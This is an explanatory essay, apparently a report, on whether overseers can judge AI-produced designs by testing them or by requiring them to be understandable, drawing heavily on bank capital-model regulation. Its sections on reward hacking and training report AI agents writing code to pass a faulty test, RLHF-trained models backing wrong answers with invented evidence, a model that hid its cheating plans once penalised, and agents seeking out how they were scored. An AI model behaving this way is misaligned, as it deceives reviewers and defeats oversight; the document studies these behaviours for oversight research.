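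A bank whose true PDs were twice as high would reach nine defaults in about 85% of recession years and almost never in other years. The test would probably catch the bank, but only once the recession had arrived and the bank needed the missing capital.

### How many clean trials are enough

An overseer can use statisticians' *rule of three* to estimate how much testing an AI design needs. If a design fails in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 trials if the design never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

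Whether an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, software that handles a million payments a day would make 100 mistakes a day.

Whether 30,000 trials are practical depends on the program. A computer can run a sorting program that many times in a moment. But if the emergency grid program faced one real emergency every 20 years, 30,000 trials would take 600,000 years, and simulations can only partly replace real emergencies.

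The trials also have to be independent and resemble the conditions of use. An engineer who measures one wireless chip 30,000 times on a cool laboratory bench learns very little about how the chip will work in a hot car.

AI systems create a further problem because they can produce so many candidate designs. Suppose a company tests 20 designs, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 uses. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An overseer who sees only the successful design will think it is safer than it is. The company could avoid this by testing that design again on new trials.

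### Punishing optimistic predictions

An overseer might not need to catch every bad design if the penalty for being caught were large enough. The 2015 version of Colliard's paper develops this idea for banks. The regulator would penalise a bank when its losses were unlikely under the model it had reported, so a bank that reported an optimistic model would face a large penalty if it then made large losses.

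Suppose a safe bank has low losses in 90% of years and a risky bank in 60%. Under the standardised approach, the safe bank would earn 9 a year on average and the risky bank 7. The regulator lets any bank that reports the safe model keep 10 in a year of low losses and nothing in a year of high losses. A bank that reports the risky model gets 7 whether its losses are low or high.

The safe bank still earns 9 on average if it tells the truth. The risky bank would earn only 6 by pretending to be safe, so it does better to be honest, and the regulator doesn't have to inspect either model.

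The scheme works only if the two models' predictions differ enough. If the risky bank had low losses in 85% of years, it could earn 8.5 by pretending to be safe, and the penalty would no longer deter it.

Sometimes outcomes differ enormously from predictions. Colliard mentions Goldman Sachs, which in August 2007 had a series of losses that should have happened, according to its models, only once every 10^135 years. Goldman survived, so a regulator could have penalised it.

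The argument fails for losses large enough to destroy the bank. Two models can agree about every ordinary year and differ only on the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody can tell from the losses which model is right until the catastrophe happens, and by then the bank has failed and has nothing left for the regulator to take.

Colliard considers several ways around this. The government could reward honesty by rescuing failing banks that had reported high risk and letting those that had reported low risk fail. The regulator could require enough capital for an optimistic bank to survive until its losses revealed that it had understated its risk, or let banks that report high risk earn extra profit. Each option is costly, and the best choice depends partly on how likely the regulator thinks each model is to be right.

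A company responsible for an AI-designed microbe that caused billions in damage would pose the same problem, because it would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

### Neural networks and French company loans

Supervisors of credit models check default counts, how well a model ranks borrowers, and whether its rating grades stay in the right order from year to year. *Return on Investment on AI* (Fraisse and Laporte, 2021) examined whether machine-learning models could pass such tests and how they would affect banks' capital requirements.

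They used data on about 230,000 French companies that borrowed from the country's six largest corporate lenders. For each bank they built a conventional regression model, like those in the supervisors' confidential validation reports, and several machine-learning alternatives. They trained the models on data from 2009 to 2014 and tested them on data from 2015, applying checks from the guide that European Central Bank inspectors had used.

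Random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, failed the tests. When given one company that later defaulted and one that did not, they rated the defaulter as riskier in 97% of pairs from the training years but only 87% of pairs from 2015. The ECB guide treated a fall of more than five points as a warning sign. The forests' grades were also less stable than the conventional model's.

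The random forests still ranked companies in 2015 at least as well as any other model, but there was a good reason to reject them. Each grade's PD comes from past defaults, and a model that has partly memorised those defaults will put almost none of them in its safest grades. Those grades then get PDs that will prove too low when new borrowers in them start to default. At one bank, the random forest cut risk-weighted assets as a share of the amount lent by 34 percentage points.

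The neural networks passed the tests about as well as the conventional models. Fraisse and Laporte built three versions, with one, two and three hidden layers. The table shows how each would have changed RWA in 2015 compared with the conventional model, using the most cautious PDs. The changes are in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Bank | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
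| 1 | +16 | +14 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −27 |
| 3 | +4 | −6 | +17 |
| 4 | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| 5 | +4 | +8 | −5 |
| 6 | −4 | −10 | +12 |
| Average | +2 | −2 | 0 |

A fall of 27 points would reduce required capital by €216 million on €10 billion of loans. The paper's text describes cuts of 2 to 27 points at all but one bank, but its figures show at least one network would have produced a cut at every bank.

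On average, the networks made almost no difference to required capital. But if each bank could choose whichever of the three needed the least capital, the average cut would be about 11 points. Supervisors might have stopped some of these choices. At Bank 5, for example, the network that needed the least capital put neighbouring grades in the wrong order in 25% of the 2015 checks. But at Bank 2, where the cut was by far the largest, the network that needed the least capital made no such mistakes.

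The saving at Bank 2 could be legitimate. Suppose a conventional model gives two companies a PD of 1% each, and a better model correctly gives one 0.5% and the other 1.5%. The average PD is the same, but under the Basel formula the average risk weight falls from 92.3% to 87.6%, because the weight rises more slowly at higher PDs. *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire* (Fraisse and Hurlin, 2024) reports that when machine learning reduces RWA, it does so mostly by sorting borrowers better in this way. The note also describes the research so far as scarce and its results as mixed.

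The French results may not apply to larger models or worse economic conditions. The largest network had only 14 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Defaults had been falling for several years by 2015, so the tests didn't show how well any of the models would perform in a new recession.

Fraisse and Laporte also noticed the validation reports mostly challenged models on their accuracy and stability, and less often on their methods or the economic meaning of their inputs. They concluded that a lack of explainability was not an obstacle to approval at the time. Supervisors seem to have relied on results more than their rules suggested.

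### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can test software much faster than banks can test loans, so judging by results should work relatively well for code. But in recent comparisons, a lot of AI-written code passed tests even though experienced programmers would have sent it back.

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give an AI system a real bug report from an open-source project and run automated tests on the fix it writes. The research organisation METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to add them to the project. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each fix.

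METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the proposed fixes (pull requests, or PRs) that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the AI systems' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when tests did. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one AI system, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

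The gap may make AI systems look weaker than they are. They had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again, and the newest system in the study dated from 2025. But an overseer who relied on the tests would still have approved the bad fixes.

The software company Cognition has since built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. The maintainers listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of those faults scores zero.

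One of their tasks shows what an ordinary test can miss. The AI system had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there.

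The second version of the benchmark has larger tasks and stricter standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the best score, 45.5%, at launch in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in a comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores combine many criteria, so 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would accept half the code.

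Stricter standards also revealed differences between AI systems that the earlier version had partly hidden. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the error in a bug report also exists in a similar place nearby, the AI system should fix both.

### When the designer aims at the test

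The calculations for loans and clean trials assume that nobody built the design specifically to pass the test. That assumption is unsafe when an AI system can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, and set out the plans in advance.

Each programming problem the agents had to solve included one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A dishonest one could break the instructions by writing code specifically to pass that test. An overseer who looked only at the test results would have accepted the cheating code and rejected the honest work.

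When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests raised the rate from 4 out of 68 to 30 out of 68. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

Reviewing the code caught cheats but often failed to deter them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning, and 2 did so after two.

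These results don't show how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work. Vaid deliberately included a faulty test in every problem and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Behaviour also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In the experiment with the largest groups, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

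Outside these experiments, AI agents have also sought out information about how they were being scored, so an overseer can't assume a test still measures the same thing after the designer has learned about it.

### What better tests can achieve

Test writers can find many weaknesses in a test before anyone relies on it. Lu and colleagues had the person who wrote each FrontierCode task try to pass its test with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The same person also wrote an unusual but correct solution to check that the test accepted it. They report 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions than on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. When the AI system writes its own tests, they also run those tests on the original, faulty program, because a test that the faulty program passes does not detect the fault.

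Keeping tests secret also helps. Cognition does this so that AI developers can't train on its tasks. An overseer could withhold some trials until a design is finished, which would deal with the problem of a company submitting 20 designs and showing only the winner.

Testers can also get more information from each trial. The Basle Committee suggested that banks test separate trading units as well as the whole bank, to help trace a fault to its source. It also mentioned testing less extreme predictions. If a bank tests its prediction of the loss it should exceed on 5% of days, it can expect 12 or 13 exceptions a year to study instead of two or three, though it learns less from them about the largest losses.

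Engineers can do something similar by testing a design under the conditions where it is most likely to fail. If a chip is unreliable only when it is hot and its battery is low, they could learn more from a few hundred trials under those conditions than from 30,000 at room temperature. But somebody first has to suspect that heat and a low battery cause problems, which requires some idea of how the chip works.

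Tests are least useful when a design behaves differently in circumstances nobody thought to try. The company with the dishonest payroll program might find the theft by setting its computer's clock forward to March. But if the theft began when an employee with a particular name retired, the company could run millions of ordinary payrolls, with the clock set to any date, and never find it.

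## Does a duty to be understandable work, and what does it cost?

A programmer who read the dishonest payroll program might find the retiring employee's name in the code without running it. A duty to be understandable depends on reviewers finding such faults when tests miss them. In the largest trial of the idea in banking, the European Central Bank (ECB) launched a review in 2016 of models that national supervisors had already approved, and inspected banks between 2017 and 2019.

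### What the ECB's reviewers found

The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* reports that 161 of the investigations concerned credit risk. A typical team of eight or nine people spent about 14 weeks at the bank, reading documents, analysing data and interviewing staff.

The teams recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% of them as serious. In investigations of models for households and small businesses, they found at least one serious fault in the PD estimates 67% of the time and in the LGD estimates 95% of the time. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but about three-quarters of its 253 decisions restricted a model in some way until the bank had repaired it. These restrictions, together with model changes that the ECB approved at the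 same time, raised the RWA on the reviewed models by 12%, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, the increase required €22 billion of capital.

One of the errors shows what reading a model can add to testing it. In the ECB's example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Several banks instead pooled the years and divided total defaults by total borrowers. In the example this gives only 2.7%, because the recent years, when default rates were low, had the most borrowers.

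A supervisor who compared that 2.7% with the latest default rate of 2.3% would have thought the bank was being cautious, but a reviewer could find the mistake by reading the formula, without waiting for a recession. A reviewer could catch a bank that leaves the bad years out of its data in the same way. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% from 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% over the last five of those years.

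The number of faults somewhat overstates how much the earlier supervisors had missed, because some faults arose from unclear rules or from countries interpreting the rules differently. The reviewers also found some faults through statistical tests rather than by reading. But tests of results alone are unlikely to have found most of these problems, and certainly wouldn't have found them as soon.

The review did not make banks' estimates fully comparable. The European Banking Authority compares them every year, and for EBA (2026) it asked supervisors to judge how far each bank's estimates differed from a benchmark. In several types of lending, supervisors considered about 10 to 13% of the estimates too low without good reason. They rarely considered more than 5% too high without good reason, so the remaining errors still tend to favour the banks.

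There has been progress, though. The range of banks' average PDs for companies, excluding extremes, narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The EBA also found that average PDs at the end of 2024 were higher than the average default rates of the previous ten years for every type of lending it examined, the opposite of what Behn and colleagues found in Germany. But those ten years included no banking crisis, and the ECB's review was only one of several reforms that could have raised the estimates.

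### Two faults that people could have read

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. That January, the office had adopted a new value-at-risk model that cut its reported risk by about half, bringing it back within the office's limits.

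Part of the fall came from a mistake in a spreadsheet. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum instead, which made movements look half as large as they were. If a value rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation found the error had lowered the value-at-risk.

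Anyone who checked one row with a calculator could have found this fault. The bank's model reviewers approved the model anyway, even though they had noticed that staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. The employee who operated it reported to the person who had built it. This happened nine months after American regulators, in SR 11-7, had told banks to have models reviewed by people with no stake in the result.

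The losses came from positions the traders chose, not from the spreadsheet, but a correct figure might have forced them to stop sooner. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a case history of how a large bank developed and used its risk models.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a different problem. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rise, such bonds lose value because investors can buy new ones that pay more. A bank can offset part of this loss if its depositors leave their money in accounts that pay little or no interest, and the longer they leave it there, the more this cheap funding is worth.

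Suppose a bank has 100 in ten-year bonds that pay 2%, funded by 100 of deposits that pay nothing, and interest rates rise from 2% to 5%. The bonds lose about 23 of their value. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for two years, the deposits offset about 5 of this, leaving a loss of 18. Changing only that assumption, to six years, raises the offset to 14 and halves the measured loss to 9.

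Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022 by assuming that its deposits would stay longer. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), concluded that the bank had changed its assumptions to make its risks look smaller instead of fully addressing them. The bank had little evidence for the new assumption, because many of the deposits were recent and the customers were unusual.

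Supervisors could read the assumption and had found weaknesses in the bank's risk management several times, but they still rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021. In *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve admits that it did not appreciate how serious the deficiencies were. The model was only one cause of the bank's failure. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, also blames rapid growth and a heavy reliance on uninsured deposits.

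In both cases, somebody who understood the model and had the authority to reject it could have stopped the problem early. This was possible because the models were understandable, but that alone gave nobody a reason to check them or to act on any faults. The ECB's teams had reason to do both, because their job was to find faults and the ECB could restrict a model as soon as they found one.

### Do people judge a clear model better?

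Reviewers may also fail because a clear model makes them too trusting. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. Each person saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and only some could see how much weight it gave each input.

People who saw the clear model with two inputs were the best at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more sensibly. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were less likely to correct it. For example, the model priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing how odd the flat was.

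The participants were members of the public with no training and only a few minutes, so a bank's model reviewers should do better. But the result still casts doubt on whether publishing a model's workings is enough to help people catch its errors.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises several experiments with more recent AI systems. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for language models in 2025. However, people relied less on wrong answers when they had a source to check or when the explanation contradicted itself.

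Lumbroso distinguishes an explanation that gets somebody to approve a decision from one that lets them check it. Suppose an AI that writes code has combined two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. The reviewer learns little from this. If the AI adds that the older version used a part of the program that no longer exists, the reviewer can check. Lumbroso proposes testing such explanations by asking a second reader to predict what the AI would have done if the facts had been different. This is close to giving the reviewer of a model new cases and asking where the model will fail. Lumbroso's examples are illustrations, so nobody yet knows how well the test works in a large organisation.

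An explanation can also become less useful if developers train an AI system to win approval. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the answers after the models were trained this way, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for computer programs.

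The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests a hurried reviewer would write. These models were small by 2026 standards, but the incentive that produced this behaviour also applies to larger ones.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a related problem while training a model that sometimes planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to cheat without writing them down. If a company trained its AI system to satisfy reviewers who check whether designs are understandable, the system could likewise learn to produce better explanations without improving the designs.

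### Training an AI system to be checkable

One way to avoid this is to train the checker as well. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems, with a method called a *prover-verifier game*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a written solution is correct. They know the right answers, so they can tell it when it is wrong.
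2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it earns one for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data, so that it learns to recognise the latest tricks.
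4. They repeat the second and third steps for several rounds.

Suppose a problem asks for the cost of 12 pens at £3 each with a 10% discount. A sneaky solution might include "12 × 3 = 36" and then subtract £10 instead of 10%. Once the verifier has learned to catch this, a helpful solution benefits from clearly showing the discount as £3.60, because the verifier can then be more certain that the step is right.

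As the rounds of training went on, people working under time limits also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them as before that training.

The clearer solutions were correct less often. The model people found easiest to check gained only about half as much accuracy from training as the model trained for correctness alone. For example, if training for correctness alone raised a model's score from 50% to 80%, the checkable version would reach about 65%. The researchers called this difference a *legibility tax*.

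People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. The method therefore produces skilled deception as well as clear explanations, and the developer has to keep the two apart. It also needs problems with known answers, which a company asking for an entirely new design wouldn't have.

Later measurements of the loss vary widely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because the model tended to mix several. This made the reasoning easier to read and reduced the model's performance only slightly. Later that year Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly unreadable reasoning before giving a clear answer. When Jose allowed one of them to use only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when the same model attempted a question many times, the readable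 attempts were no less accurate than the others. The model may have come to depend on unreadable reasoning even though it didn't need it to answer accurately.

These figures concern how a model writes out its reasoning, and a design can be opaque even if the reasoning behind it is clear. A developer might avoid the loss by using one model to find a solution and a second to rewrite it for the checker. That could work well for a mathematical argument, which has steps to rewrite, but it is less promising for a Princeton chip, because the search that produced the layout may have left no argument to rewrite.

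### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A mandate also needs people who can review the designs. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that relying on AI weakens this ability. Someone who used to solve a problem step by step now receives a finished answer and checks only whether it looks plausible. While the AI is usually right, nobody notices the loss until something unusual goes wrong and the reviewer has to work out why.

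Lin and colleagues think reviewers don't need to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software reviewer can forget the details of a programming language, but must still be able to say what should always be true of the program and how it could fail. They call the minimum understanding needed for meaningful oversight a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", and argue that oversight would collapse quite suddenly below it. Nobody has measured where such a threshold lies.

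There is some direct evidence of lost skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish medical centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one growth that might become cancerous in 28% of patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22% when they worked without it. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

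A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research for Anthropic published in January 2026, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks.

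People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code. Encouragingly, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional Go players' decisions improved markedly after AI surpassed them. But Go players study the AI's moves and then have to play matches without its help, so they practise constantly and quickly find out if they have misunderstood something. An overseer could copy this by regularly giving reviewers a design with planted faults to examine without AI.

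### What legibility costs in accuracy

If people can't understand the best design, a rule requiring understandable designs makes them use a worse one. How much worse depends on the task. For predictions from tables of facts about people, the loss of accuracy has often been small. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS, which has a 137-item questionnaire, was right about 65% of the time, while a simple formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

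Results in medicine are similar. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in 2019 that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, for predicting patients' outcomes. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons with sound methods, and did better mainly in comparisons with weaknesses that could have biased the results. The French credit models fit this pattern too, since the neural networks made almost no difference to required capital on average.

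This evidence is getting old, and the gap may be widening. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables, beat the previous best methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A simple model may also do well on average but badly on the cases that matter most.

For other tasks, no simple model performs nearly as well as a complex one. Nobody can predict a hurricane's path or a protein's shape with a formula that fits on a page. Requiring understandable designs for these tasks would mean giving up most of the benefit, or at least waiting until researchers could explain the designs. The loss is therefore smallest for the kind of model banks use to judge borrowers, and probably largest for the designs that make people want AI.

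A fair comparison should also count errors that a clear design would have helped people find, such as the pneumonia network's rule about asthma. Measured accuracy therefore overstates what people lose by choosing a model they can read.

### Reviewers' time

Each ECB investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including checks and the final report. If everyone on the teams worked full time during the 14 weeks on site, the 200 visits alone took more than 500 person-years. Even then, the ECB could examine only the most important credit models. Before the review began, it had too few specialists to handle banks' requests for approval of new models and changes. It filled the gap partly with outside consultants, which required rules to stop them from working for the banks on related matters.

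Faults can also take a long time to fix. More than 40% of the ECB's orders gave banks between 12 and 18 months to comply, and others allowed longer. A related European programme to repair credit models was supposed to be mostly complete by January 2022. According to the EBA, in September 2025 some banks were still using models that only partly met the standards, and expected to finish during 2026. Some had already built the new model and were waiting for permission to use it. A duty to be understandable can therefore keep a worse model in use while reviewers examine its replacement.

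The ECB acted sooner on trading models by raising each bank's capital multiplier according to the number and seriousness of the faults the bank had not yet fixed. On average, it added 0.63 to the basic multiplier of 3, an increase of about 21%. A bank could keep using a poorly documented model, but faced a higher capital requirement until it fixed the documentation.

### When closer monitoring produces less information

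A mandate may also discourage companies from learning about their own designs. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) sets out a theory of how this could happen in banking. A bank chooses how detailed a risk model to build, and a regulator chooses how closely to monitor it. A regulator who monitors closely is more likely to discover everything the bank knows, and can then use that information to forbid investments the bank wants to make.

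In their example, with the amounts multiplied by 100, a bank owes its creditors 100 and can spend 100 on a project that pays 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The economy is in one of four equally likely conditions.

| Condition | Chance of success | Average gain to everyone | Average gain to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −80 | −17 |
| B | 40% | −20 | +22 |
| C | 40% | −20 | −8 |
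| D | 80% | +60 | +60 |

The project is worthwhile only in condition D, but the owners also want it in B. If it fails in B, the bank has only 30 left to repay the 100 it owes, so its creditors bear much of the loss. In C the bank has other assets worth 80, which the owners would lose.

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the exact condition, or a rough one that shows only whether the condition is A. The regulator allows the project if it expects a gain based on the information it has. The table shows the average outcomes across all four conditions.

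| What the regulator sees | What the bank builds | When the bank invests | Gain to owners | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | detailed model | D | 15 | 15 |
| everything | rough model | B, C and D | 18.5 | 5 |
| only the rough model | both | B and D | 20.5 | 10 |

If the regulator will see everything, the owners do better with the rough model, because with a detailed one they would lose the project in B. The bank then invests in C as well, which helps nobody. If the regulator agrees to look only at the rough model, the bank also builds a detailed one for itself and uses it to avoid C. The average gain is then 10 instead of 5, even though the regulator knows less than the bank.

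Close monitoring is still best when the bank badly needs the information for its own decisions. If the bank in the example owed only 80, its owners would have more of their own money at risk, so they would build the detailed model even under full monitoring. The regulator could then limit investment to D, for a gain of 15. Close monitoring is also best when the bank gains so little from information that the regulator would have to stop monitoring almost completely to persuade it to produce any. With so little monitoring, the regulator would learn hardly anything from the extra detail, so it might as well monitor closely and accept a rougher model. Between these extremes, partial monitoring can be better.

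The result depends on strong assumptions that the regulator can't tell the bank which model to build and that it keeps its promise not to look further, even when it would like to. Real supervisors do set minimum standards. The Basel rules, for example, require a bank to have at least seven grades of borrower, so it can't respond to scrutiny by sorting its customers into two. Leitner and Yilmaz suggest that penalties could have the same unwanted effect as monitoring if the regulator punishes a bank only for investments it knew were bad, because the bank can then protect itself by not finding out. They also mention that drug companies might prefer not to study a possible side effect too closely if a regulator would see the results.

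No one has shown that the ECB's review had this effect. According to the EBA, the share of EU banks' healthy loans and other exposures under the IRB approach has fallen since 2020 and is now below half. Some banks may have decided that an approved model was no longer worth the effort, although changes in the rules and in the kinds of loans banks make could also explain the fall. A bank that gives up an approved model may keep a private one for its own lending decisions, and its supervisor then has less reason to ask what that model predicts.

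## How far the banking experience applies to AI designs

The bank studies don't show that opaque models caused the trouble. Behn and colleagues compared loans from different lenders to the same German firm. Both lenders had estimated the risk with internal models, and nothing suggests that the approved models were harder to understand than those still waiting for approval. But a low estimate saved capital only for the lender whose model had been approved. The economists conclude that sophisticated rules can backfire when strategic misbehaviour is hard to detect. Rules can backfire in this way even if everyone understands the model.

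Most of these models weren't very opaque. According to the EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023), most institutions still used variants of regression to calculate capital for credit risk, and only a few used decision trees, random forests or other machine learning. The French banking federation explains in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members avoided sophisticated machine learning partly because it was hard to interpret and partly because they didn't know whether regulators would accept it. Banking therefore offers little experience of truly opaque capital models, in part because its rules discouraged banks from building them.

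A bank can misuse a model that everyone understands. Suppose a model has six inputs and a published formula, and one input is a loan officer's score for the quality of a firm's management. An officer who gives the firm a 4 instead of a 3 lowers its probability of default from 0.5% to 0.4%, which cuts the required capital by about 10%. Someone who understands the formula still can't tell from it whether the firm deserved a 4.

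If banks' discretion over their models caused most of the harm, independence and incentives matter more than whether a design can be understood. An overseer of AI designs should ask who produced the evidence for a design and what they gain from its approval. For a chip, the overseer could choose the tests and have a laboratory with no stake in the result run them. Neither step requires understanding the chip's layout, just as German supervisors could have learned a lot from the interest rates banks charged without understanding the banks' models.

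Complexity may still have made things worse, because a complex model gives its builder more choices. A bank free to pick the most favourable of the three French neural networks, for example, could often have cut its capital requirement. Nobody seems to have run the ideal experiment, in which one group of banks submits readable models and another group with identical incentives submits unreadable ones.

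*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), a study of consumer lending, comes fairly close. It compares two ways to regulate a lender whose interests differ from the regulator's. The regulator can allow only simple models that it fully understands, or it can allow any model and set conditions on a simplified summary of how the model behaves.

One example is home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against the value of their house. Having one is a sign of a reliable borrower in good times and of a risky one in bad times. The lender cares about the average over both, while the regulator cares about bad times. If a summary shows only how the model treats past defaults, the lender can still count the credit line in a borrower's favour. The regulator can stop this if the summary covers credit lines.

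The economists tested the idea on a credit-scoring model with over 500 inputs, trained on data from more than 200,000 borrowers. In the fairness test, the unrestricted model approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Conditions on a general-purpose summary of the model reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and conditions on a summary designed to reveal group differences nearly closed it. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap only to 3.5 points and made predictions considerably worse.

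Blattner and colleagues conclude that a regulator should insist on fully transparent models only when its interests conflict sharply with the lender's, or when simple models perform nearly as well. For their main theoretical results, they assume that the regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, which is generous to the regulator. But the study still gives a good reason to ask a few targeted questions about a model instead of requiring all models to be simple, provided the overseer knows what to ask about.

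### Bad loans that buyers cannot find

Evidence from another part of finance bears more directly on opacity. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies securities that pool many loans and pay investors in full unless too many of the loans default. Pooling normally protects buyers who can't tell good loans from bad ones, because a few bad loans make little difference if the seller spreads them evenly across the pools. The paper shows how a seller could arrange the bad loans to do much more harm.

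Suppose a bank has 1,000 types of loan, with 100 loans of each type, and groups them into 1,000 securities, each made up of 100 loans of different types. Twenty of the types are worthless because their loans always default, and only the bank knows which types these are. The other loans default half the time, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. A security pays out unless more than 65 of its 100 loans default.

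If the bank mixes the loans at random, each security gets about two worthless loans, and about two of the 1,000 securities fail. If the bank instead puts all 20 worthless types into the same 100 securities, about 12 fail, but buyers who suspect nothing pay the same price.

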